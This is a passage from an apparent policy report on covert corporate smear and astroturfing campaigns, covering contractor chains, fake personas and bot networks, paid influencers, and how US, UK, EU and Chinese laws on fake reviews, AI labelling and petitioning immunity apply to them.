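| Subcontractor and public affairs firm | 3 | 0.8% | $1.6 million | −$1 million |
| Subcontractor, public affairs firm and law firm | 4 | 0.16% | $320,000 | +$260,000 |

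The last row is profitable only if no firm leaks the client's name. If all three firms know the name and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3%, which costs the client nearly $6 million on average. The chain therefore works only if the lower firms don't know who the client is. A law firm suits the top of the chain because lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality. But even a single firm with a 1% chance of leaking the name would cost the client $2 million on average, more than three times what the smear is expected to earn. For a large company, this kind of deniability makes sense only when the potential gain is large.

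A long chain of intermediaries doesn't always hide the client. The Times of Israel's *Alleged pro-Qatar influence campaign by PM’s aides continued after Oct. 7* (2025) relayed an allegation by the newspaper Haaretz that Qatar had paid for an image campaign through a company's British subsidiary. The company allegedly hired two others, Perception and Koios, to run it. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a chain of similar length in which the client is on record. A contractor called Piro filed papers under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register. The papers name the State of Israel as the client and include a $900,000 invoice that passed through the advertising agency Havas. An American company paying for a campaign against a domestic rival would not have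 to file such papers.

When a contractor uses software to do the faking, fewer people might confess. But if the contractor uses an AI company's online service, that company can examine the contractor's account. According to CyberScoop, Meta and OpenAI traced much of a 2024 campaign of fake accounts and websites to Stoic, a marketing firm in Tel Aviv that had used generative AI. A contractor can avoid this scrutiny by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. The Jerusalem Post reports that a New York Times investigation found groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots.

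### Contractors who deceive their clients

Secrecy also makes it hard for clients to control their contractors. The buyer of a covert campaign can't easily ask previous customers for references, and can't sue over bad work without admitting that it ordered the campaign. The broadband industry paid contractors to recruit supporters, but the contractors made them up.

In a more recent example, the client does not seem to have wanted anything covert. In July 2026 the technology journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré received an email from a publicist, June Barton, offering to introduce her to the founder of RiseGuide, a wellness app. Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, reported that Barton did not exist. Barton's profile picture still carried part of a watermark from a website that generates fake faces, and her email domain redirected to Movchan Agency,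 a public relations company in Britain that used a roster of such personas. RiseGuide's founder confirmed that the agency worked for the company but said that they "were not aware of these practices".

The founder's denial is believable because the emails openly promoted RiseGuide, so the fake name hid only the agency. A plausible motive is that a journalist who blocks one publicist will still receive emails from the next, though this is a guess. RiseGuide apparently paid for ordinary publicity but bore the embarrassment.

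Few prices for covert work are public, and the known ones vary widely. Broadband for America paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. A group of Israeli contractors known as Team Jorge charged millions of dollars, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, an investigation in which undercover reporters recorded the group's sales pitch. The reporters verified that the group could get into targets' messaging accounts and run campaigns through fake accounts. The group also claimed to have worked on dozens of presidential elections, which a client would have had no good way to check.

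A client can protect itself by demanding progress reports or paying only for results, but this creates evidence, as the reports Samsung got from its agency did. So a client has to choose between supervising its contractor and being able to deny knowing what the contractor did. Contractors also have reputations to protect, and the British public relations firm Bell Pottinger collapsed after one of its campaigns was exposed. That might make an established agency more careful, but a business that works under false names can choose new ones.

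### Invented people for hire

A fake persona can also be used to get information out of opponents. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that advocates for AI regulation, received an email in April from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the title of an article that Chen supposedly hadn't written yet, came from a generic address and offered only a written interview, with loaded questions. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates and campaigns on AI companies. Johnston concluded that AI had probably written the email and almost everything on the site.

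A fake reporter is useful because people answer reporters' questions. If Calvin had replied, whoever ran the site would have had quotations from an opponent to use as they liked. Real reporters also ask loaded questions, but an interviewee can check their name and employer.

Other sellers offer fake audiences in bulk. In New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026), Joe Lim, who ran the company Floodify for three years, says that at its peak it had 65,000 dummy accounts and on a typical day posted 50,000 videos that were meant to look like the work of ordinary users. He says Floodify promoted music for all the major record labels. He also estimates that 90% of what people see online is disguised advertising, but he is not a neutral judge because he used to sell it.

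Some sellers still use real people because a human face is convincing and apparently cheap. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* describes Virelox, a company that created video channels for clients and paid "ghost creators" to read scripts on them. Its owner said it used AI to make about two channels a day and released 2,500 videos a week for businesses. The speaker in these videos is real, but the opinion belongs to a client the viewer may not know about. For a firm that wants to fool buyers, the difference between this and a fully artificial influencer may not matter much.

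Lim and Virelox mostly describe promotion, and neither describes attacks on a rival. However, a network that can post 50,000 compliments could just as easily post that many complaints about a competitor.

### The accounts that defended Nvidia

Nvidia makes the chips that most advanced AI systems run on, and it wants to sell more of them to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* reported on 10 November 2026 that a network of more than 400 apparently fake accounts had been supporting Nvidia for a year. Model Republic is published by The Midas Project, a group with strong views on AI companies. But most of the posts are public, and Johnston, who wrote the report, linked to archived copies that anyone can check.

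The accounts had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit since November 2025, mainly against export controls, which limit the chips American companies may sell to China. They posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. They also attacked Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive disagrees with Nvidia about chip exports. When the Financial Times raised questions about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's personal ties to China, dozens of the accounts defended him. Six argued in nearly the same words that he had already said in May that Nvidia's most advanced chips weren't going to China.

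Officials and lawmakers were frequent targets. Dozens of accounts replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter controls. One account replied "Peabrains" to a post by the House of Representatives' committee on China. Another sent Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove the same accusation of lying three times in eight minutes. Insults are unlikely to win over a legislator, so the network may have been trying to make the controls look unpopular to other readers. The replies would also fit the work of a contractor paid by the post.

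The best evidence that the network was for hire is that the same accounts also supported the Rapid Support Forces, a militia that the United States has accused of genocide in Sudan's civil war. Real enthusiasts for chip exports have no obvious reason to do that. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself that the accounts were fake, because real supporters repeat arguments they have read. X listed about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States, but warned for nearly all of these that the location might be wrong. That is suspicious, but ordinary users also hide their location.

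Some of the 400 could still be real people. In the August before a Norwegian general election, the Israeli company Cyabra reported that 269 fake profiles had targeted the prime minister. Fact-checkers at Faktisk.no contacted the man behind one profile that Cyabra had labelled fake, and he told them he was "definitely a real human being."

Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business, and the article's web address includes the name Koios. If this is the Koios in the Qatar allegation, its earlier work would still not show who paid for the posts about Nvidia. Such links can easily mislead. According to CTech (2025), the Israeli newspaper Calcalist called an American businessman a partner in Koios, which could have led readers to infer wrongly that he took part in the Qatar campaign. Calcalist retracted the whole story in November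 2025, saying that he was only a passive investor.

Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and was still trying to identify their source. Nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for them. It had an obvious interest in the message, but so did its investors, Chinese buyers of its chips and anyone else who profits from the trade. A consultant could have ordered the work without telling the company. An enemy could even have bought clumsy support to embarrass Nvidia, as some Amazon sellers bought fake praise for their rivals, although a year of posting seems long for that purpose.

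Nobody has shown that AI wrote the posts, either. The near-identical defences of Huang look more like people or programs copying a script. By this report's definitions, the campaign was astroturfing if somebody paid for it, but not necessarily AI fabrication.

### Paid influencers and the fight over AI rules

Real people also appear to have been paid to post about Nvidia. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published six days after the report on the fake accounts, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to promote articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Udinmwen (2026), in *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, put their reach at 14 million followers.

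The payment system made the posts traceable. Urban Legend, a marketing company, pays influencers according to how many readers click a link or take some further action, so it has to know which influencer sent each reader. Each link took readers through an intermediate web address, which recorded the influencer and the campaign, and then almost instantly to the article. Many of the final addresses also contained "urban_legend". Model Republic searched for the intermediate address and found more than 8,000 posts, most of them not about AI.

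This is good evidence of who organised the posts but much weaker evidence of who paid for them. One post identified itself as an advert and mentioned Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Urban Legend, which declined to comment, serves clients with conflicting aims, so identifying the sponsor of one campaign doesn't reveal the sponsor of another. Model Republic also found signs that sponsors had bought some of the articles. One site ran an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours.

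Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI, so influencers may have taken money from that side too. The sample is heavily imbalanced, but a group that watches AI companies is more likely to look for campaigns that help those companies. An investigator with the opposite sympathies might find more campaigns urging caution.

Earlier reports show that similar posts prove little. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) described suspiciously similar messages from more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), the surge began the day after President Trump formally approved Nvidia's sale of its H200 chip to China. But the approval was news, and commentators often react to news at the same time. The Midas Project later learned that one participant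 recruited for Influenceable, another company that arranges paid posts. Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* acknowledged that this connection was "not a smoking gun", because the same people work for several firms and may also join campaigns without pay.

### From similar wording to payment records

The table ranks evidence by how close it brings an outsider to the client, starting with the weakest.

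| Evidence | What it can establish | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording or timing | The posters may have shared a source | Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Accounts that serve unrelated causes | One operator probably runs them | The accounts that defended Nvidia |
| A domain, computer code, tracking link or sending platform | Which contractor did the work | Movchan, Urban Legend, Stoic, the Southern California heater emails |
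| An admission or disclosure | Who ordered the work, if the statement is true | Facebook against Google, the Williams pipeline emails, one advert for Build American AI |
| Contracts, invoices or bank records | Who paid whom, and often for what | Samsung against HTC, Piro's work for Israel |

If The Midas Project is right about the link to the Israeli operation, the Nvidia accounts would move down one row, still two rows above the one for payment records.

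Technical evidence can identify a contractor precisely. Researchers investigating Stoic found source code for its fake websites in a public code repository, NPR (2024) reported. The code mentioned the company's internet domain, and the username resembled a founder's name. Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) similarly used digital infrastructure to identify a campaign by another Israeli company, which had trained government employees in Angola.

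The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign* cites documents showing that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had hired Stoic. The ministry denied involvement. The contractor's name in the code could not settle that dispute, because code doesn't record who paid the programmer.

Documents can also be disputed. In an ongoing lawsuit, Hollywood publicist Stephanie Jones accuses another publicist, Melissa Nathan, of helping to create anonymous websites that attacked public figures. Everything-PR's *Melissa Nathan Smear Sites* (2026) reports that Jones has submitted texts, emails and invoices from one of Nathan's former employees, and that the filings mention a $4,000 payment. Nathan has denied under oath any involvement in the sites, and no court has ruled on the claim. An invoice for "digital services" may be evidence of a payment but not of what the buyer thought it was buying.

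AI mainly weakens the evidence in the first row. Alethea's *PromptPasta* examined X accounts that used language models to vary their wording while pushing the same political messages. A search for identical sentences would miss most of such a network. AI can also give each persona its own history and interests, which makes accounts harder to group. It does much less to hide a payment, since the contractor still has to receive the money. But a client can disguise the fee as legal or strategic advice, and outsiders rarely see payment records without a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator with the power to demand them.

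## Which laws protect rivals and customers?

A company that suspects a competitor of smearing it can sue and seek payment records that journalists rarely see. Its main claims in the United States are false advertising, disparagement and defamation. Suppose an electric bicycle maker pays a contractor for an AI-made video of a rival's bicycle catching fire in a garage, and the contractor posts it under the name of an invented customer. The rival loses 1,000 sales, each worth $400 in profit, for a total loss of $400,000. The bicycle maker picks up 600 of those sales and earns $240,000. Courts would treat these amounts differently under each claim.

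### Three claims over one fake fire

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, also lets a business sue over false statements of fact in advertising. The rival would have to prove that the video was false, was likely to deceive many buyers about something they care about, and hurt the rival's sales or reputation or was likely to. This should be fairly easy if the fire never happened. The judge could order the maker to remove the video and hand over its profit, and could award up to three times the rival's loss, or $1.2 million. The judge could not count the same sales in both awards. In exceptional cases the loser also pays the winner's legal fees. P&G's award against the Amway distributors came under this law, so the judge could have tripled it.

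Fake reviews can count as false advertising too. In *Vitamins Online v. Heartwise*, a federal appeals court in 2023 upheld an order requiring a supplement seller to give a competitor about $9.5 million in profits. The seller had made false claims about its ingredients and manipulated its Amazon reviews.

But the act covers only commercial advertising or promotion, so it doesn't cover a prank video or one from an agency that only wants clicks. If nobody knows who posted the video of the fire, the rival has nobody to sue and can't prove that the video was an advert. Customers can't use the act at all, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it protects only commercial interests in sales or reputation. A customer who bought a worse bicycle because of the video would have to rely on state consumer law.

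To win a disparagement claim under state law, the rival must prove that the statement was false, that the author knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. AI fabrication makes the author's knowledge easier to prove, since whoever fabricated the fire knew that it never happened. A real customer who mistakenly blamed the battery for a fire would probably not be liable.

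The loss is harder to prove. Courts traditionally want the names of lost customers, or sales figures that rule out other causes. If only 100 buyers cancelled orders and blamed the video, the rival could prove a loss of $40,000. The bicycle maker could pay that in full and still be $200,000 ahead, unless a jury added punitive damages.

Defamation law protects the reputation of a person or company, not of a product. A fabricated video of a rival's bicycle burning might not defame the rival, but it would if the invented customer added that the rival knew about the fault and hid it. Many states let juries presume that such an accusation caused harm, which gives the rival an advantage over a disparagement claimant. A prominent company may have to prove that the author knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. That is easier to prove when the video is fabricated.

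A smear may be exposed too late for the victim to sue. In California and New York a company usually has one year from publication to sue for defamation, and Namyang's smear of Maeil took longer than that to become public.

### Suing somebody without a name

A company that doesn't know who attacked it online can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena requiring the website to reveal the account's email and IP addresses. To protect honest critics, many courts first require the company to try to notify the author and to show evidence that its claim could succeed. A federal law, Section 230, shields the website itself from most claims over what its users post.

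An IP address may lead only to a contractor abroad, whom an American court can't easily compel to answer. If the contractor is in the United States, the company can demand the contractor's invoices and emails and question its staff under oath. A long chain of intermediaries can then protect the client much less. In the earlier example, an investigator with a one in five chance at each of three steps reached the client 0.8% of the time. If subpoenas raised the chance at each step to three in five, that figure would rise to about 22%.

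Many victims will still hesitate to sue. Suing gives the story of the burning bicycle more publicity, and the customer the company thinks was invented may turn out to be real. If a company sues a real critic by mistake, judges in many states can dismiss a weak suit over public speech early and make the company pay the critic's legal fees.

### The rule on fake reviews

Customers depend mainly on public agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could already sue over deceptive reviews but usually could not seek a fine for a first offence. Its 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials, which took effect on 21 October that year, lets it do so in federal court. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists the six practices it prohibits:

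- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- posting reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
- running a supposedly independent review site that the company controls
- suppressing bad reviews by intimidation, or hiding them while implying that the rest are complete
- buying or selling fake followers, likes and similar signs of popularity

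A review is fake if the reviewer does not exist, never used the product or misrepresents their experience, whether or not AI wrote it. The ban on paying for reviews that express a particular opinion also covers a firm that buys negative reviews of a rival.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. It did not rise in 2026 because a lapse in government funding left officials without the inflation figure needed to adjust it, as OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains. If each review counts as one violation, a firm could face penalties of up to $5.3 million for 100 fake reviews.

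For more than a year the FTC hardly used the rule. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies. DLA Piper (2025) took the letters as a sign that the agency would look for violations of the rule, not only act on those that turned up in other investigations. The first known case came in April 2026, against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight offered free and discounted products for five-star reviews, that its employees and suppliers wrote reviews, and that bots ran fake profiles that posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

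The order imposed a $4 million judgment but suspended part of it because TruHeight and its owners could not pay in full. They must pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*. That payment roughly equals the maximum penalty for 14 fake reviews, and it also covers the company's unsupported health claims.

In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service for allegedly inventing local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews of them. The suit seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. In October the FTC brought two more cases involving reviews, one against a company that promised to help sextortion victims (Newsroom America) and one against an alleged government impersonation scheme (FTC, 2026).

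The largest sum came in November, when the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included allegations it had suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. But the settlement also covered late deliveries, obstacles for customers with complaints, and misleading statements about supply chains, so it doesn't show what the review claims would have cost alone.

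All these cases concern firms that allegedly improved their own image. No widely known case under the rule involves a firm faking complaints about a competitor.

### The case against Rytr

The FTC also tried to act against Rytr, a supplier of AI writing software. Rytr's tool had an option for testimonials and reviews that could produce unlimited detailed reviews from a few words. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC argued that the option had almost no legitimate use. In December 2024, under a settlement that Rytr had accepted, it banned the company for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews.

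Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who objected that the tool had lawful uses and was not inherently deceptive, and that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deception, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported that the agency cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which agencies should undo decisions that unduly burden AI. The FTC also found that the original complaint had not supported any violation, and said the law does not condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

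Ferguson's objection about knowledge is strong, because the FTC's reasoning could also make a word processor's maker responsible for forged letters. But the complaint had a better argument than the number of reviews, which was that Rytr added specific details the user had never supplied, much as the film-merger site invented a memory for the producer. A real customer who typed "good shoes" and received a paragraph about arch support would publish a false review without meaning to. The FTC could have banned the invented details and left the rest of the tool alone. Neither that order nor the original would have restricted fakers much, because any general chatbot will write a review. The reversal leaves responsibility mainly with the business that posts the review.

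### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a firm broke consumer law and fine it without first going to court. It has had this power since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and it can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. The act bans writing or commissioning fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them.

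The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has specifically banned fake reviews since 2022, but only those meant to promote products. A fake complaint about a rival does not fit this wording well, though the directive's general ban on misleading practices might cover it. National authorities enforce the directive, and when several act together against a cross-border violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the firm's turnover in the countries concerned. Competitors can also sue under national laws. In Germany, a firm that makes damaging factual claims about a competitor's products must prove they are true, so the rival bicycle maker would not need to prove that the fire never happened.

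China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, deals most directly with smears. It prohibits a business from fabricating or spreading false information that harms another business, and from instructing somebody else to do so, which covers clients who write nothing themselves. The law also bans using fake purchases, fake reviews or malicious returns to turn a platform's rules against another business, as somebody apparently did to the rifle-scope seller on Amazon. The fine for a smear can reach 5 million yuan, or about $700,000.

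The table shows the estimated maximum fine for a campaign of 100 fake reviews by a firm with a yearly turnover of $10 million and by one with a turnover of $10 billion. The estimates assume that the EU firm made all its sales in the countries concerned, and that each country set the lowest maximum fine the directive allows.

| Law | Firm with $10 million turnover | Firm with $10 billion turnover |
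|---|---|---|
| US rule on reviews | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| UK 2024 act | $1 million | $1 billion |
| EU directive, cross-border cases | $400,000 | $400 million |
| China's revised law | $700,000 | $700,000 |

American penalties grow with the number of fakes, so they threaten a small firm that posts thousands of fake reviews much more than a large firm that posts a single devastating review. British and European penalties grow with the size of the firm, so they are better suited to deterring large companies like those that had little to fear from the fines in Taiwan and South Korea. The Chinese fine would do little to deter a large carmaker, though the victim can also sue for damages.

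### Do labelling laws bind a liar?

Newer laws require labels on AI content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, but not the labelling duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

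The California AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires developers to embed hidden data in AI-made images, video and audio, listing the company, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers must also offer a free tool that reads the data. On 30 September the state amended the act through SB 1000, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 extended the act from systems with over a million monthly users to any system publicly accessible in California, but dropped the duty to offer users a visible label.

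From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for the hidden data and show it to users, and from 2028 camera makers must let users add similar data to genuine recordings, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue, so the rival bicycle maker could not. The act does not cover text, so it does not apply to fake written reviews or letters.

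A firm that pays for a fake battery fire won't label it as AI-generated. Its contractor could use a downloaded model that adds no mark, or remove the mark afterwards. C2PA, a widely used standard for provenance data, reveals tampering but does not stop anyone from removing the data, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Another law, listed among the September signings in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), forbids deleting digital watermarks. But an authority would have to identify the contractor before it could enforce either law, and by then it would have a stronger case over the lie itself.

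The hidden data could still catch careless fakers. If the contractor used a popular AI service and forgot to remove the data, the rival could show within minutes that the video of the fire was AI-made. The rival might then ask a court to order the service to reveal which account created the video. But once most AI videos carry hidden data, viewers may be more inclined to believe an AI video without it.

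In September, California's governor signed SB 1050, which requires a clear notice when an advert prominently features an AI-made performer (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). Unlike a similar New York law, it covers audio-only adverts (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). It will mostly affect honest advertisers, since a firm like the bicycle maker doesn't want anybody to know that its video is an advert.

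### People whose faces companies fake

A person who appears in a company's faked advert usually knows whom to sue, because the advert carries the company's name. On 9 June 2026 the influencer Molly Tranchin sued the lingerie company EBY in federal court in California. Tranchin alleges that EBY replaced the promotional video she had supplied with an altered one that appeared to show her breasts through a sheer bra. The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026) reported that she had let EBY publish through her Instagram account, so followers would have thought she had posted the video herself. She has 400,000 followers and a family-friendly image, according to *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* (Casady, 2026).

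Tranchin's claims include defamation, breach of contract, copyright infringement and violation of California's law on non-consensual sexual deepfakes. She wants damages and an order that EBY delete every copy. If her allegations are true, a company faked a real person's body to sell a product and made little effort to hide who benefited.

The fashion model Francheska Pujols made a milder accusation against the retailer Rainbow USA. Her complaint said that Rainbow had permission to use certain photographs and videos of her but then created AI images of her that the agreement did not cover, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026). She has since dropped the lawsuit so that the parties can settle privately (Ejoh, 2026). If they do, the public may never learn what the images cost Rainbow.

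Public awards can be small. In 2025 a jury awarded the rapper Megan Thee Stallion $75,000 against the blogger Milagro Cooper, including $50,000 for promoting a sexual deepfake of her, according to ABA Journal's *If you can't shake it off, demand it be taken off*. The lawsuit alleged that another musician, Tory Lanez, was paying Cooper, but it did not name him as a defendant, so only Cooper was held liable. A similar outcome would benefit any client who works through others.

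An executive could bring similar claims if a competitor cloned their voice. Tobey and colleagues explain that California is extending its older laws against using people's likenesses without permission to cover digital replicas, but those laws apply only to advertising and certain other uses. They might not cover a cloned voice in a private call to a supplier, though defamation and fraud laws would.

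### Which penalties are large enough to matter?

The Lanham Act has produced the largest known awards between competitors, but mostly against defendants who were easy to identify, such as the Amway distributors and the supplement seller. The bicycle maker behind the fake fire would be harder to identify. It stands to make $240,000, so a $1.2 million award deters it only if it thinks its chance of losing in court is above one in five. If it puts that chance at one in twenty, the expected award is $60,000 and the smear is still profitable.

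British fines could deter even a large company, but the regulator's first investigations under its new powers, in November 2025, dealt with prices and sales tactics. Nobody is widely known to have paid a fine under the British act for attacking a rival. The European and Californian labelling rules are only months old and were written mainly for developers and advertisers who operate openly.

The FTC's rule could do more against smears than its record suggests. A rival that sues for disparagement has to prove its lost sales, but the FTC only has to prove that the reviews were fake and that the firm knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The FTC can also demand an agency's records before it files a case, and a smeared company can check the supposed customers against its sales records. Together, they could trace the buyer of a hundred fake complaints.

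## Which laws protect regulators and courts?

A rival can sue over a faked battery fire that scares away its customers, but it has a much weaker case if the bicycle maker deceives the government. Suppose the maker sends state legislators 1,000 letters in the names of people who never wrote them, all demanding a battery standard that only its own bicycles meet, and the legislature adopts the standard. The rival may lose as many sales as it would from the faked fire. Antitrust law lets a firm collect triple damages from competitors that illegally shut it out of a market, but it probably won't help here, because US courts shield attempts to influence government from most antitrust claims. Lawyers call this petitioning immunity, or the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s.

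### The railroads' disguised campaign

After the Second World War, American railroads were competing with truckers for long-distance freight. Twenty-four of them hired the public relations firm Carl Byoir, which produced publicity against heavy trucks and presented it as the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. Truck operators sued, and a trial court ruled that the railroads had broken the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

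The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). The justices reasoned that representative government depends on people telling officials what they want, and that much of the useful information comes from people with something to gain. They also thought that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to regulate business, not politics. They called the deception "reprehensible" but held that it made no difference under the act. The practice was also common, as the truckers had used front groups too and every public relations firm the railroads interviewed had offered the same technique.

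The trial court had not found any particular statement in the campaign to be false. Under the four-part test, the railroads lied about the speakers and the sponsor, not about events.

The Court left an exception for a campaign that is "a mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business. "Sham" here refers to the firm's aim, so forging letters doesn't by itself make a campaign a sham. In 1991 the Court explained that the exception covers people who use a government process itself as a weapon, without caring about the result. The bicycle maker that forges letters wants the battery standard, so the exception doesn't apply. It might apply if the maker filed one baseless objection after another to a rival's factory permit, just to keep the rival tied up in hearings.

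### Why lies to a court count for more

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), a group of trucking companies had allegedly agreed to oppose nearly every application by their competitors for operating rights, regardless of merit, and had paid into a joint fund in proportion to their income. The Court sent the case to trial under the sham exception. It added that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" lose their immunity in a court, or before an agency that is deciding a case. Justice Potter Stewart objected that nobody in the case had alleged any misrepresentation, so the remark was not needed to decide it.

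The distinction between lobbying and litigation makes sense. Legislators hear from all sides, expect exaggeration and can vote for almost any reason, while judges have to decide on the evidence the parties supply, often under oath, so one false document can settle a case. If judges policed the honesty of lobbying, they would also have to rule on political arguments.

Agencies are harder to classify because they do the work of both legislatures and courts. The Federal Communications Commission acted much like a legislature when it repealed net neutrality in 2017, while an agency deciding on a single company's permit acts more like a court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that petitioning immunity protected Merck from an antitrust suit by vaccine buyers who accused it of misleading drug regulators about its mumps vaccine. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, urged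 the Supreme Court to clarify whether the immunity covers fraud, arguing that knowing lies to bodies that decide cases serve no useful purpose.

The immunity shrinks when a firm deceives or manipulates a private body. Many American states and cities adopt as law the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes. In 1980 the association's members voted on adding plastic conduit, a pipe that protects wiring, to a code that already allowed steel. The biggest steel-conduit maker and its allies followed the association's rules but recruited 230 new members, all real people, just to vote no, and the proposal lost by four votes.

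In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the steel maker had no antitrust immunity for the harm the code did in the market by itself. The justices reasoned that a private standard depends on safeguards against biased members, so following the rules was not enough. This limit on immunity is narrow. In a later case, described in A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington to Private Standard Setting Organization*, competitors had influenced a private body whose standard then influenced state regulators. The appeals court applied the immunity because the alleged harm came from the government's decisions. A bicycle maker that packs the vote on an industry battery standard would therefore be liable if shops stopped selling a rival's bicycles because of the standard itself, but perhaps not if they stopped because a state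 had copied it into law.

### Fraud and free speech

Petitioning immunity is mainly a defence against antitrust claims, but the tobacco companies tried to use it in their appeal against Judge Kessler's 2006 racketeering ruling. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that the immunity does not protect petitions based on fraud or deliberate misrepresentation. The court upheld the liability of every defendant except two industry bodies, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009).

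Federal fraud law is harder to use against a firm that deceives only a regulator, because it generally requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The tobacco companies' fraud was aimed at smokers' money. In 2020 the Supreme Court threw out convictions over lane closures on a bridge into New York because the officials involved had corrupted a regulatory decision but had not tried to take property. The same reasoning could protect a firm that forges letters to get a favourable rule. Even the government's tobacco case, which it could bring under the fraud statutes, took ten years to get through the appeal.

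The First Amendment also limits how broadly legislators can ban lying. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), six of the nine Supreme Court justices struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have won the Medal of Honor. The lead opinion held that falsehood alone does not remove constitutional protection, but it accepted laws against perjury, fraud and false statements to government officials. A general ban on misleading the public about a policy would therefore be much more vulnerable to challenge than a ban on forging letters to an agency, which should be safe. Legal challenges have already blocked two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

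### What prosecutors can still punish

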